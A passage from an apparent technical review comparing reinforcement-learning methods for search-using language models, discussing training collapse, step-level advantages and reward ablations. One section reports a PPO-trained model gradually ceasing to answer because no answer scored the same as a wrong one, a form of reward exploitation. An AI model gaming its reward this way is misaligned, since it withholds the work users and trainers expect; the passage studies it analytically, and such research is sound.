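| Tree-GRPO | 52.47 | Step 147 of 205 |
| StepSearch, with rewards for good queries | 48.36 | Not applicable (uses PPO) |
| CalibAdv | 56.70 | None |

Stable training on outcomes alone beat both methods with signals for intermediate steps, which is good evidence that instability caused much of plain GRPO's poor accuracy. But CalibAdv, which uses information about the steps, did even better.

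CalibAdv reduces the penalty on a search step in proportion to the share of its documents that correct attempts also retrieved. In the perfume example, this would spare the useful searches in C and E while still penalising E's last line, which TIRESRAG-R1's shared advantage can't do. CalibAdv can't help when every attempt at a question is wrong, which Jiang and colleagues found to be very common early in training. It would also count documents as good if they were retrieved in an attempt that reached the right answer by a lucky guess.

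CalibAdv also puts the opening think tag into the prompt, so that training no longer pushes the tag's probability up and down, and scales up the positive advantages on final answers to balance the negative ones. Wu and colleagues added the parts one at a time. Putting the think tag in the prompt allowed training to finish and raised F1 from 49.15 to 52.63, softening the penalties raised F1 to 56.25, and balancing the final-answer advantages raised it to 56.70. Garbled outputs still made up about 7% of the total until the last step eliminated them.

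So almost half of the gain came from a change that uses no information about which steps were good. Even the effect of softer penalties depends only partly on that information. When Wu and colleagues halved every penalty on a search step, F1 was 55.1, only 1.6 points below the full method.

#### A collapse that does involve the reward

Xu and colleagues describe a different kind of collapse, in which a model trained with PPO on an F1 reward gradually stopped giving answers. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed about the same. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for an attempt with no search and another 0.1 for an attempt with no answer prevented this, and average exact match rose from 0.391 to 0.429. The same model trained on an exact-match reward scored 0.422.

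They explain that a missing answer and a wrong answer both earn zero, so the model takes the easier option of not answering. This can't be the whole explanation, because exact match also gives zero for both, yet it was more stable in their experiments. F1 gives some wrong answers partial credit, which should make answering more attractive.

#### Mistaking collapse for a bad reward

A model approaching training collapse can produce errors that look like the three failures. If it garbles a query, the search returns nothing useful, and a judge will record insufficient retrieval. Garbling the last line after sound reasoning looks like an answer-reasoning mismatch. Someone who examined only that model could easily conclude that the outcome reward had trained it to make these errors.

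Collapse also distorts comparisons between rewards. Wu and colleagues scored each collapsed run at its last checkpoint before the collapse, so their plain GRPO model had completed less than 30% of its training. Jin and colleagues used a similar rule when they tested the format reward. This is fairer than scoring a model after it collapses, but if an extra reward happens to delay collapse, any benefit of the additional training is attributed to that reward. The same doubt applies to TIRESRAG-R1, because removing its filter lowered accuracy far more than removing any of its rewards.

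To separate the two effects, one could train two models with a stabiliser such as Deng and colleagues' loss term, give only one of them the intermediate reward, and count the three failures in each at the same training step. If the counts were about the same, the intermediate reward's main effect would be to keep training steady.
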